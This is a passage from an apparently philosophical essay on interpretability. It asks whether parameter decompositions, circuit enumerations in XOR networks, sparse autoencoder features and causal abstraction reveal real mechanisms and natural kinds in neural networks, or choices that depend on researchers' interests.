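Bushnaq and colleagues think they can improve on this, but they also argue that it would be unreasonable to require perfect robustness. A network may contain more circuits than neurons, and then each idle circuit adds a little noise to the computation. The noise mostly cancels out, but an adversary who removed only the idle circuits with negative noise could change the output drastically, even though we would not normally say that the network was using any of them.

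Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition should be. They suggest looking at which ablations people will realistically want to perform, and on which inputs. This is a sensible engineering standard, but it makes the definition of an unused part depend on what someone plans to do with the network.

### How many mechanisms there are

Each of the 10,000 pieces lies within one weight matrix, but a mechanism may span several, so researchers have to decide which pieces together form a mechanism. They do this using minimum description length, the principle that the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Braun and colleagues derive both minimality and simplicity from it.

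Suppose we want to describe what a network did on an input $x$ by listing the components it used. For each one we have to give a name, which takes $\log_2 C$ bits if there are $C$ components to choose from, and a description of its contents, which takes $\alpha$ bits for each unit of rank $r_c$:

$$\text{cost}(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \left(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\right)$$

If we merge two pieces into one component, we need one name instead of two whenever the network uses both pieces, but we have to describe both even when it uses only one.

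Take two rank-one pieces that are each active on 10% of inputs and both active on 6%. At least one of them is then active on 14%. Let a name cost 10 bits, enough to pick one component from a list of 1,024, and let the contents of each piece cost $k$ bits. The average cost per input is

$$\text{separate: } 0.20\,(10 + k) \qquad \text{merged: } 0.14\,(10 + 2k)$$

The table gives the cost in bits for two values of $k$, and for two other amounts of overlap.

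| Both pieces active on | Separate, $k=5$ | Merged, $k=5$ | Separate, $k=20$ | Merged, $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 6% of inputs | 3.0 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 1% of inputs | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 9.5 |

With a 6% overlap, the network has one mechanism here if $k$ is 5 and two if $k$ is 20. The number changes when $k$ reaches 7.5 bits, even though the weights, inputs and outputs stay the same.

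The other rows fit realism better. Pieces that are always active together are best grouped together whatever the penalty. At an overlap of 1%, which is what chance would produce if the two pieces were unrelated, keeping them separate is better at any penalty above about 0.6 bits. Penalties of 5 and 20 bits lead to different answers only when the overlap is between 5% and 8%.

How much the penalty affects the count therefore depends on how many pairs of pieces in a real network are neither nearly inseparable nor nearly independent. If there are few such pairs, any reasonable penalty will give much the same count, but if overlaps are spread evenly, the count will change gradually with the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues did not vary the penalty carefully and seldom used the merged components, because they could usually interpret the pieces without merging them. Running the merging procedure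 at many penalties on the pieces they already have would show how much the count changes.

### Where the price comes from

The number of components determines the description length of a component's name. The description length of its contents depends on $\alpha$, which has to be chosen separately. Braun and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as a setting that controls the resolution of the decomposition. At zero, all the components merge into the original network, and as $\alpha$ increases without limit, they all break up into rank-one pieces.

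Bushnaq and colleagues explain the choice of $\alpha$ by imagining two readers. One receives the full list of components and then reads about a whole dataset, so for each input this reader needs only the names of the components involved. The other reads about a single input and needs the contents of every component involved. $\alpha$ controls "how much we care" about the length of what the single-input reader has to inspect. An investigator who wants to know why a model produced one strange answer should set it high and will get many small components, while one who wants a unified account of the whole model should set it lower and will get fewer, larger ones. Craver said that the number of mechanisms depends on what people want to explain, and $\alpha$ represents that dependence in this method.

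Filan raised a good objection to leaving this trade-off open. Description length is supposed to settle such choices, as when we use it to decide how many terms to include in a curve fitted to data points. Sharkey replied that an investigator still has to hold some quantities fixed, such as how much error to tolerate. He expected a Pareto frontier, a set of descriptions that can't be made shorter without getting worse in some other respect, and doubted that any one of them would be best overall.

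A realist cannot avoid the choice by tolerating no error at all, because some tolerance is necessary for there to be any parts. Greater accuracy requires more bits for each piece, so with no tolerance the number of bits would grow without limit, and the rule would merge only pieces that are always active together. But idle circuits add a little noise, so almost every piece would count as active on almost every input, and the rule would merge them back into the whole network.

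### The language and the data

A description's length also depends on the language we write it in. Sharkey told Filan that he is not committed to gradient estimates or to rank as the measure of simplicity. Adding up ranks layer by layer favours mechanisms that stay within one layer, which brings back one of the divisions the engineers made. He regards the division of the weights into directions in parameter space as fundamental, though he thinks components that simply add up may not be the only useful kind.

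Bushnaq and colleagues' deeper worry is that their method looks for a short description of the weights involved in the network's computation, which may not give them the short description of the computation itself that they want. They have no general measure of how simple a computation is.

The induction circuit shows how much the language can matter, because its two heads act at different positions in the text. The merging procedure counts pieces as active together only if they are important at the same position. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the query and key pieces of an induction head might never meet this condition. The procedure would then never group them into one mechanism, however reliably they worked together.

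Better methods could remove this defect, so it is evidence of ignorance more than of interest-relativity. Some languages are also plainly better than others. Waves suited to multiplication gave the shorter description of networks that multiply, and no one had to state a purpose to see this. The realist's difficulty is that no one has shown that a single language is best for every part of a network.

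The choice of data again raises the question of which phenomenon is being explained. Filan asked whether the method would count a car's steering wheel and speedometer as one part, since both are active whenever someone is driving. Sharkey answered that this depends on which function of the car we want to understand. If the function is to get a person from one place to another, and the driver ignores the speed, removing the speedometer changes nothing. The engine and the brakes are easier to separate, because drivers don't brake all the time. Filan concluded that the inputs have to be varied enough to separate the parts, as when a mechanic tests the speedometer on its own.

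The same thing can happen to the two pieces in the table. Suppose we change the mixture of texts so that each piece is still active on 10% of inputs but both are active on only 3%. At 5 bits per piece, merging them now takes 3.4 bits and keeping them separate takes 3.0, so one mechanism has become two without any change to the weights. The overlap is a fact once the training text is fixed. But Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that researchers with a narrower question might decompose a model using only part of the data, and they could reasonably get a different count.

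Much still does not depend on our purposes. Once we have specified a piece, an input and an ablation, the network determines how much the output changes. It also determines how often two pieces are important together on a given body of text. Pairs that are almost always important together belong together under almost any choice of weights, and pairs that almost never are belong apart. Kaiser's conditional realism therefore survives in the form that the inquirer chooses the weights, the language and the data, and the network determines the rest.

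Filan asked Sharkey whether the method works because networks have a true decomposition or because it finds the nicest way for us to divide them. Sharkey was undecided. He said that even the designer of a toy network might be entitled to call the intended explanation better than its rivals only because it is shorter and simpler. If so, the realist needs one description to be shorter than all the others. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition of the language model from different random starting points, the closest matches between the rank-one pieces had an average similarity of only 0.28. Pieces pointing in the same direction would score 1, and untrained pieces scored 0.01. They think it quite possible that a network has a space of equally good decompositions, in which case settling exactly how to measure length and simplicity would still not single out one set of mechanisms.

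## Testing whether the decomposition is unique

If a network has one correct decomposition, independent searches for it should agree. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their search repeatedly on a language model, and the results did not agree closely. The search method may have caused the disagreement, because each run finds only one candidate and can miss better ones. In a very small network, researchers can avoid this problem by listing every candidate explanation and counting how many meet their criteria.

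### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for networks trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It might compute OR (1 if at least one input is 1) and NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1), then output 1 when both results are 1. Explaining the network requires identifying which logic gates it combines and which neurons compute them.

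Researchers usually look for such an explanation in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

The first way is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every subgraph of the network on its own and kept those that always computed XOR correctly. They then tried to assign a logic gate to each neuron. An interpretation was valid if they could divide each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that matched its gate, given the gates assigned to the neurons feeding into it.

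The second way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Suppose researchers think a certain neuron computes the algorithm's OR step. They run the network on one input, record that neuron's activation, and insert it while the network processes another input. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The algorithm passes if its output matches the network's after every possible swap.

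The explanation failed to be unique in four ways:

- **Circuits:** 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly.
- **Interpretations:** each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.
- **Algorithms:** Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network, and both passed.
- **Locations:** the same algorithm fitted different sets of neurons. There were 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms together.

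No network had exactly one interpretation. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700.

### How different the explanations are

Many of these explanations differ less than one would expect from the numbers. The 85 circuits need not be minimal, so two of them may differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the answer. Méloux and colleagues also list the results for a second XOR network of the same size, which show what some of the rival explanations look like.

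Four of the 56 formulas tried on this network passed the swapping test. One is "NAND and OR", and another is "not (AND or NOR)", where NOR is 1 when both inputs are 0. By De Morgan's laws, these are the same formula with 0 and 1 exchanged at the intermediate steps, and the same neurons implement both. The other two are equivalent in the same way and only add a redundant step. All four therefore describe essentially one method of computing XOR.

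The interpretations of circuits have a similar problem. One circuit in this network has 24 valid interpretations. In half of them a certain neuron computes NAND, and in the other half it computes NOR. The two readings put the cut-off between 0 and 1 at different activations, which suggests that the neuron has three levels:

| Number of inputs equal to 1 | Neuron's activation | Read as NOR | Read as NAND |
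|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 1 | 1 |
| One | Middle | 0 | 1 |
| Two | Low | 0 | 0 |

The neuron seems to count how many inputs are 1. An interpretation that allows only 0s and 1s has to discard part of this count, and it can do so in two ways. If we allow three values, we can keep the whole count and don't have to choose between the two. They conflict because they describe the network in unsuitable terms, as happened when researchers analysed multiplication with waves suited to addition.

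Some of the ambiguity about location may also come from wrongly looking for a single OR neuron. Two neurons in this network carry the value of OR, so an algorithm that uses OR once can fit either of them. If the output normally depends on both, a full explanation should include both, just as an explanation of how the body regulates its blood should include both kidneys.

A realist can therefore ask for stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out, as the theory of causal abstraction requires. They doubt that simplicity would be enough to choose between explanations, since having one extra node is a poor reason to reject an explanation that is entirely different from its rival. The theory of causal abstraction also has formal limits, which matter for Khalidi's account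 of kinds.

Harder tasks might also reduce the number of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number fell between one gate and four, then showed no clear change. But they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. This is weaker evidence about large models than it looks, because those layers were as small as the XOR networks and the task was easy. Méloux and colleagues fairly reply that anyone who expects explanations to become unique at larger scales should show why they would.

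### When a larger dictionary splits a feature

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, so researchers compare the results of different searches instead. Most of this work uses sparse autoencoders. A researcher chooses the number of features in the dictionary, and training then adjusts them to keep the following total low:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{activity of the features})$$

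Here $h$ is the network's activation, $\hat{h}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using features. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once.

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature in it divides into smaller ones. Feature splitting had already given reason to doubt that dictionaries find such a set. In one earlier study, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This could mean that the small dictionary had merged three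 real features or that the larger one had divided a single real feature.

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries were complete by moving features between them, which they call stitching. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, each with a dictionary of between 768 and 98,304 features. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller one was missing something, and if the error rises, the feature mostly duplicates what was already there. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that resembled nothing in the 768-feature dictionary. Adding all the features without a counterpart to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

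"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an autoencoder's features are atomic by training a second autoencoder to reconstruct each one from a few simpler features. This "meta-autoencoder" reconstructed 49,152 features from 2,304, using about four for each, and explained 55% of their variance. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others. The meta-autoencoder's features also resembled those of an ordinary autoencoder of about the same size.

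The penalty on activity helps explain this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features can describe every coloured shape, but it needs two active features for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active feature and scores better, even though the network represents nothing new.

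The penalty can also produce splits that correspond to nothing in the data. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a test on artificial data with two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features scored better than the best two-feature dictionary over a wide range of penalties.

Shi and colleagues also describe absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. Suppose 9% of words begin with S but are not "short", and another 1% are "short". A correct dictionary uses one feature ("begins with S") for the first group and two ("begins with S" and "short") for the second, an average of 0.11 features per word. If the "short" feature also carries the first-letter information, the general feature can stay inactive on that word. The reconstruction is just as good, but the average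 falls to 0.10. One study found this in the language model Gemma 2 2B, where a feature for words beginning with S did not respond to "short".

We can recognise incompleteness, false splits and absorption as errors without first stating a purpose, so they don't support the interest-relative reading. The colours and shapes are better evidence for it, because "blue", "square" and "blue square" may all be true descriptions of what the network represents. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task.

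That conclusion may be premature. As Shi and colleagues point out, the meta-autoencoder reconstructs the directions of features and doesn't test what the model does with them. We could activate "blue" and "square" separately and together, and check whether their combined effect on later layers is the sum of their separate effects. If it is, nothing in the network's later computation requires a separate feature for blue squares. If the combined effect differs from the sum, that is a reason to count the combination as a unit, whatever task the researcher has in mind.

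### Different seeds, different features

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. A number called the seed determines the random values from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that saw the same activations in the same order and differed only in their seeds. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a similarity of at least 0.7 out of a possible 1, both in what activated them and in what they contributed to the reconstruction.

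In a small model, Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, they shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features still had clear interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

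Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement, with 94% of features matching between two dictionaries of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute such differences to the size and design of the autoencoder. Earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and an older design that penalises feature activity. Paulo and Belrose's main experiments used a newer design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features. In their experiments, agreement fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training.

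Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Longer training reduced the proportion of unstable features but did not eliminate them. About 8% were still unstable after ten times as much training data as in the main experiment.

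The design of the autoencoder made a large difference on the same layer:

| Design | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity (older design) | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Fixed number of active features (TopK) | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most reproducible design gives the least accurate reconstruction, so we can't assume that the most reproducible features are the true ones. Runs of a method can also agree for uninteresting reasons. Shi and colleagues report that one design seemed highly reproducible only because every run started from the same values. When the runs started from independent values, its advantage disappeared.

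Reproducibility still seems to reflect something about the trained network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatic methods still produced convincing descriptions of the features. In the trained model, removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned phrases more often for stable features and fragments of words more often for unstable ones.

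Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses. They are right that no single dictionary is complete. But training can end at many different solutions, so some of the disagreement between runs may come from incomplete searches. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and trained the resulting dictionary a little further. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary, and its features were more stable. Combining runs therefore removes some of the disagreement, which we wouldn't expect if it came only from people's purposes.

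### Subspaces as the real units

Unstable features may reappear as a group even when they don't reappear individually. Suppose two surveyors map the same field, one measuring distances north and east and the other measuring north-east and south-east. They give each tree different coordinates but agree about where the trees are. Similarly, two autoencoders may find the same plane within a network's activations and describe it with different pairs of features.

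Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this could happen by building artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the autoencoders found much the same plane.

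In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run occupied nearly the same subspace as those from another. Hu and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should look for whatever stays the same across training runs. A method may first give clear results at a level that reflects details of one implementation, while the stable organisation lies at another level. A realist could then say that the real units are subspaces and that the individual features within them are only coordinates.

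This is a promising reply, but the subspace in GPT-2 is too large to be a convincing unit. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, it takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, and it contains features ranging from punctuation to word fragments. We therefore learn little about what a feature does from knowing that it lies in this subspace. The realist needs smaller subspaces, each with an identifiable role. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

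The days of the week may be a better example. Shi and colleagues describe studies in which language models represent the seven days as points around a circle. In Mistral 7B, replacing only the part of a layer's activation that lies in the circle's plane had most of the effect of replacing the whole activation. The plane is a small subspace with a fairly clear role, but its interpretation is still open because a model that compresses several related one-dimensional features can produce a similar circle.

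### Doubts about discrete features

Curved representations also suggest that some questions about the number of features have no answer. An autoencoder could describe a curve with a few features that together span the space it lies in, or with features that each respond to one stretch of it. In the second case, a larger dictionary can divide the curve into more stretches. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on Llama 3.1 8B do something like this with years, where some features respond to a decade and others to a year's last digit. If a representation varies smoothly, the curve can be real even though the network doesn't determine how many parts it has.

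Some researchers who work on sparse autoencoders accept that networks represent many things as directions, but question what they call the strong feature hypothesis, that networks represent everything this way and that each direction has one meaning. Finding thousands of interpretable directions doesn't show that a network represents nothing in other ways. A feature's meaning may also depend on which circuit uses it.

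Their argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described a chess programmer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description fit how the program played, but nothing in the program represented this rule. The tendency came from many other processes working together. A language model could likewise follow a grammatical rule, or pursue a goal, without having a feature for it. A complete list of features would then leave out some of what the model can do, even if researchers reproduced the list many times.

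This is a strong objection to treating features as the basic parts of a network, but a weaker objection to realism about mechanisms, because the parts of a mechanism don't have to represent anything. The chess program's habit has a mechanism even though no part of that mechanism represents the rule. Parameter decomposition also doesn't require each mechanism to correspond to a direction in the activations.

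### From many explanations to interests

When a network permits several decompositions, our interests don't necessarily single one out. Someone who agrees with Craver might argue that they must, because nothing in the network does. But Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the standards for explaining it, and thousands of explanations still met those standards. If the classification depended on our interests, stating a purpose should have settled it. Similarly, Paulo and Belrose trained with different random seeds but wanted the same thing from every run, so a difference in purposes can't explain why the dictionaries differed.

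Results like these show underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one explanation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare it to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals a difference that was already there. Similarly, a test that a thousand explanations pass may be too weak to detect the differences between them.

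Dictionaries of different sizes raise a separate issue. When a larger dictionary correctly divides a smaller one's feature, both descriptions can be true, just as a sample can be both chlorine and chlorine-35. Realists of Dupré's kind already accept this pluralism.

To argue from non-uniqueness to interest-relativity, Craver's defender would have to show two more things. The first is that the competing decompositions would pass every possible test, not only the ones researchers have used so far. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions, so no experiment can decide between them. Even in that case, a realist can say that the two formulations describe a single structure in different terms, as "NAND and OR" and "not (AND or NOR)" do.

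The second is that a purpose would decide between the remaining decompositions. Joshi and colleagues offer some support for this, arguing that different tasks require different degrees of precision. Finding the right subspace may be enough to steer a model's behaviour, but editing a particular piece of knowledge may require the individual features. However, they also note that a decomposition into correct individual features would be enough for all these tasks. If the network has one, our purposes determine only how much of it we need to find.

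Convention has the most room where the network fixes a subspace but no particular axes within it. Researchers can then choose different axes to suit their tasks without being mistaken. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, this could apply to the 10% of features that were unstable, and perhaps to some of the 38% that were neither stable nor unstable. The stable half gives the realist a firmer basis, but only for one dictionary size and one autoencoder design. A feature that reappears in every run at one dictionary size might still split at the next.

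## Applying the causal-node account of kinds

Even if a network had only one correct decomposition, we would still have to ask which of its parts form natural kinds. Boyd looks for the mechanism behind a cluster of properties, and Craver's problems about boundaries and abstraction arise because people have to decide what that mechanism includes. *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi, 2015) offers an account of kinds that doesn't rely on mechanisms and so might avoid these problems.

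### Core and derivative properties

Someone who knows the exact colour, lustre and malleability of a piece of gold can infer that it melts at 1,337 K, and someone who knows its melting point, density and conductivity can infer its colour. The structure of gold atoms causes both the colour and the melting point, and neither of these causes the other. Khalidi calls such causes the kind's core properties and their effects its derivative properties.

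Gold's core properties are its atomic number, 79, and any one of a few mass numbers (the total of protons and neutrons). The mass number matters because most nuclei with 79 protons break up too quickly to take part in chemical reactions. These core properties cause others, such as the atom's radius. When many of these atoms come together under suitable conditions, they cause gold's colour, density and melting point.

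Khalidi represents this as a graph in which each vertex is a property or combination of properties, and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. Core properties $Q$, together with background conditions $C$, cause derivative properties $P$, which may cause further properties $R$. The graph describes a recurring type of process, not a single event. A natural kind is a vertex from which many arrows lead, directly or through other vertices.

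The causal-node account doesn't require homeostasis or any mechanism that holds the core properties together. These properties may occur together for different reasons in different kinds, and in the most basic particles perhaps for no reason at all. But the account still excludes some groupings, such as Khalidi's example of identical widgets that a billionaire has a factory make on a whim. The widgets share a mass, a length and a material only because the blueprint specifies them, and these properties don't combine to cause anything else, so the widgets are a poor candidate for a natural kind.

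How natural a kind is also depends on how many effects its core properties have and how reliably they produce them. Gold's core properties have a great many effects, while an electron's have fewer but produce them with hardly any exceptions.

Khalidi regards all this as realism. In a later chapter, *Cognitive Kinds*, he argues that people's interests affect which causal structures they study but do not shape those structures. Several kinds may lie close together, so researchers can move a boundary slightly and still capture a real kind. He also thinks that things people make, including AI systems, can belong to real kinds.

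### Induction heads as a vertex

An induction head has two plausible core properties: it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and it copies that token. The graph would then look like this:

1. The background conditions are that the text repeats itself and that earlier layers supply the information the head needs to find the right position.
2. Under these conditions, the core properties together raise the model's score for the token that came next last time.
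3. The higher score reduces the model's error on repeated text and makes it more likely to copy passages word for word. In small attention-only models, it also seems to produce most of the improvement in prediction as a text goes on.
4. A separate edge starts from the attention alone. In the indirect-object circuit, later heads use it to locate the first mention of a name, and the copied token is of no use as an answer.

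An ablation adds a derivative property to the graph only when it reveals a new effect, as when Feucht and colleagues found that models began to paraphrase. On the theory of causation that Khalidi uses, one property directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stayed fixed. So if ablating a head raises the model's error on repeated text, the increase is evidence for an edge already in the graph rather than a further derivative property.

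The derivative properties also have to go beyond the definition. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated random tokens, so the finding that these heads help models predict such tokens isn't very informative. Their effects on ordinary text and on the indirect-object task are more informative. Induction heads therefore fit the account better than the widgets do, but they have far fewer known effects than gold, and some of those effects have exceptions. In Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, for example, removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads did little harm to learning from examples.

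### One process and three graphs

Onishi and Serpico object that several graphs can represent the same causal process. Suppose property $Q_1$ causes $P$ when it occurs with either $Q_2$ or $Q_3$. We could draw one vertex for "$Q_1$ and either $Q_2$ or $Q_3$", or separate vertices for "$Q_1$ and $Q_2$" and "$Q_1$ and $Q_3$". We could also draw a vertex for $Q_1$ alone and treat the other two as background conditions.

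Induction fits this pattern. Let $Q_1$ be the property of copying whatever token a head attends to, and let $P$ be a higher score for the token that came next last time. The head also has to look one step past the earlier occurrence, and a network could arrange this in at least two ways:

- $Q_2$: the copying head looks for a label left by a previous-token head, as in the standard induction circuit.
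- $Q_3$: an earlier head finds the previous occurrence and passes on the number of its position, and the copying head looks for the next number.

The three graphs then give three classifications:

| Vertices | Background conditions | Kinds |
|---|---|---|
| "$Q_1$ and either $Q_2$ or $Q_3$" | Repeated text | One kind: induction heads |
| "$Q_1$ and $Q_2$"; "$Q_1$ and $Q_3$" | Repeated text | Two kinds: label-matching heads and position-counting heads |
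| $Q_1$ | Repeated text, and $Q_2$ or $Q_3$ | One broader kind: copying heads, including name movers |

No experiment could decide between these graphs, because they represent the same causal facts. Onishi and Serpico make the same point about gold. If a tiny difference in temperature doesn't affect some property of gold, we could treat the temperature as a background condition, or we could count gold at each temperature as a separate kind. A rule for drawing graphs would settle how many kinds there are, but if the rule were a convention, that number would be conventional too.

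Khalidi's definition suggests choosing the vertex with the most edges. This would favour ever narrower kinds, since a more specific property has all the effects of the general one and may have others. Position-counting heads, for example, might also fail on texts longer than any in training, because the position numbers would be unfamiliar. If we counted only edges, we could end up with a separate kind for each network. Khalidi's other measure, how generally the connections hold, favours broader kinds. Magnus points out in *Epistemic categories and causal kinds* that one kind can be more natural than another in some respects and less so in others, so there may be no overall ranking.

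A realist can do better by looking for a point where different causal routes meet. Once a head attends to the right position and copies the token there, that token's score rises in the same way whether the network found the position using labels or position numbers. The method makes no further difference to the output, which is a reason to treat induction heads as one kind.

The same idea applies to another of Onishi and Serpico's examples. Uranium-238 decays into thorium-234, so all of thorium's properties are effects of something earlier. They ask whether this makes thorium's properties derivative, in which case thorium would not be a kind. But thorium's later behaviour depends on what its atoms are like now, not on where they came from. Similarly, a head's attention is an effect of its weights and earlier layers, but it can still be a core property relative to what happens next.

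This reply works for someone who wants to explain the model's output. Someone who wants to predict when the head will find the right position, for instance in a very long text, needs to know which method it uses, and so has reason to recognise two kinds. Both groupings fit the graph. Magnus suggests that "K is a natural kind" may be incomplete until we name a domain, and he thinks Khalidi's account is compatible with this. There would then be one kind of induction head in the domain of next-token prediction and two in the domain of how heads find positions. The causal facts about each domain are real, but someone has to specify which domain they mean.

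### Jantzen's dynamical kinds

The philosopher Benjamin Jantzen tries to avoid the choice of graph. Onishi and Serpico explain that he groups systems by the changes that make no difference to their causal structure, in order to avoid the problem of grain. A change is a dynamical symmetry of a system if the final state is the same whether we make the change before or after some other process. A dynamical kind contains the systems that share a set of these symmetries.

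An ideal induction circuit has a symmetry. Suppose we replace every token with another according to a fixed code, so that "cat" always becomes "seven". We get the same result whether we encode a repeated string and let the circuit continue it, or let the circuit continue the original string and then encode the answer. Circuits that use labels and circuits that use position numbers share this symmetry, so on this test they belong to one kind, however we draw their graphs.

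Onishi and Serpico reply with the example of allergies. One person reacts to a substance that makes no difference to another, so the two don't share that symmetry. If we consider every substance, and everything else that people react to differently, we may end up with a separate kind for each person. We can avoid this by considering only some of the changes, but then our interests may determine which ones.

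This applies to trained networks too. A real induction head is unlikely to treat all tokens exactly alike, so someone has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Symbolic induction heads, which continue patterns such as ABA whatever the tokens are, also survive the change of code. To separate them from ordinary induction heads, we need to test other changes, such as adding unrelated words between the repetitions. Jantzen's account makes the choice of graph less important, but it requires a list of changes to test.

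### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

Networks avoid some of the difficulties that organisms present. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what would remain to be explained if scientists could record and alter any brain activity without limit. They say researchers are often in this position with neural networks, constrained mainly by computing power. Khalidi notes that a participant's dreams the night before might affect the result of a psychology experiment. A researcher can run a network repeatedly on the same input without comparable interference, and can trace an exception to its cause.

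Full access gives us the detailed causal graph, with a vertex for every activation. But "attends to what followed an earlier match" isn't one of those vertices, so we need a rule for getting from the detailed graph to a simpler one. Causal abstraction is the main attempt to provide such a rule. It says that a simpler model correctly describes a network if interventions on the two have matching effects:

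$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network and $H$ is the simpler model. The map $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the simpler model's variables, and $\omega$ translates each intervention $i$ on the network into an intervention on the simpler model. We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and apply it to the simpler model.

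Geiger and colleagues give an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. In the simpler model, $B_1$ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, $B_2$ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if $B_1$ equals $B_2$. In the network, one neuron computes the first input minus the second and another computes the second minus the first, with negative results set to zero. Both neurons are zero if the first two inputs are equal, and only one is zero if they differ, so the pair can stand for $B_1$. Another pair stands for $B_2$.

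To test the match, we can run the network on the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0, where $B_1$, $B_2$ and the output are all 1. We then replace the activations of the first pair with those from a run on 1, 0, 0, 0. This changes $B_1$ to 0, so the simpler model's output becomes 0, and the network's output should too. Méloux and colleagues used the same sort of swap.

Causal abstraction rules out many descriptions, but more than one can satisfy it. Geiger and colleagues show that we can also describe this system with two other variables. $D_1$ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, exactly like $B_1$, while $D_2$ contains the final answer, which the output copies. We can compute each pair of variables from the other, so neither description loses any information. But $B_1$ has an edge to the output and $D_1$ does not, even though they always have the same value in normal operation. This is awkward for Khalidi's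 account, because the number of edges that leave a vertex depends on which other variables we put in the graph.

This is because changing $D_1$ while holding $D_2$ fixed changes $B_1$ and $B_2$ together, and their effects on the output cancel out. In the network, we can change $B_1$ alone by changing one pair of neurons, but we have to change both pairs to change $D_1$ alone. A realist could prefer $B_1$ and $B_2$ because they correspond to separate parts of the network. In larger networks, however, the variables of interest are usually spread over many neurons, so researchers have to look for them in combinations of activations.

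### When any algorithm fits any network

Researchers do this with an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of variables. They swap the value of one of these variables between two runs and convert the result back into activations. The simplest map leaves the neurons as they are. A linear map rotates the space of activations, so that a variable can lie along any direction. A non-linear map can bend the space and may be a neural network with several layers.

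Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under fairly weak assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish every input from every other.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
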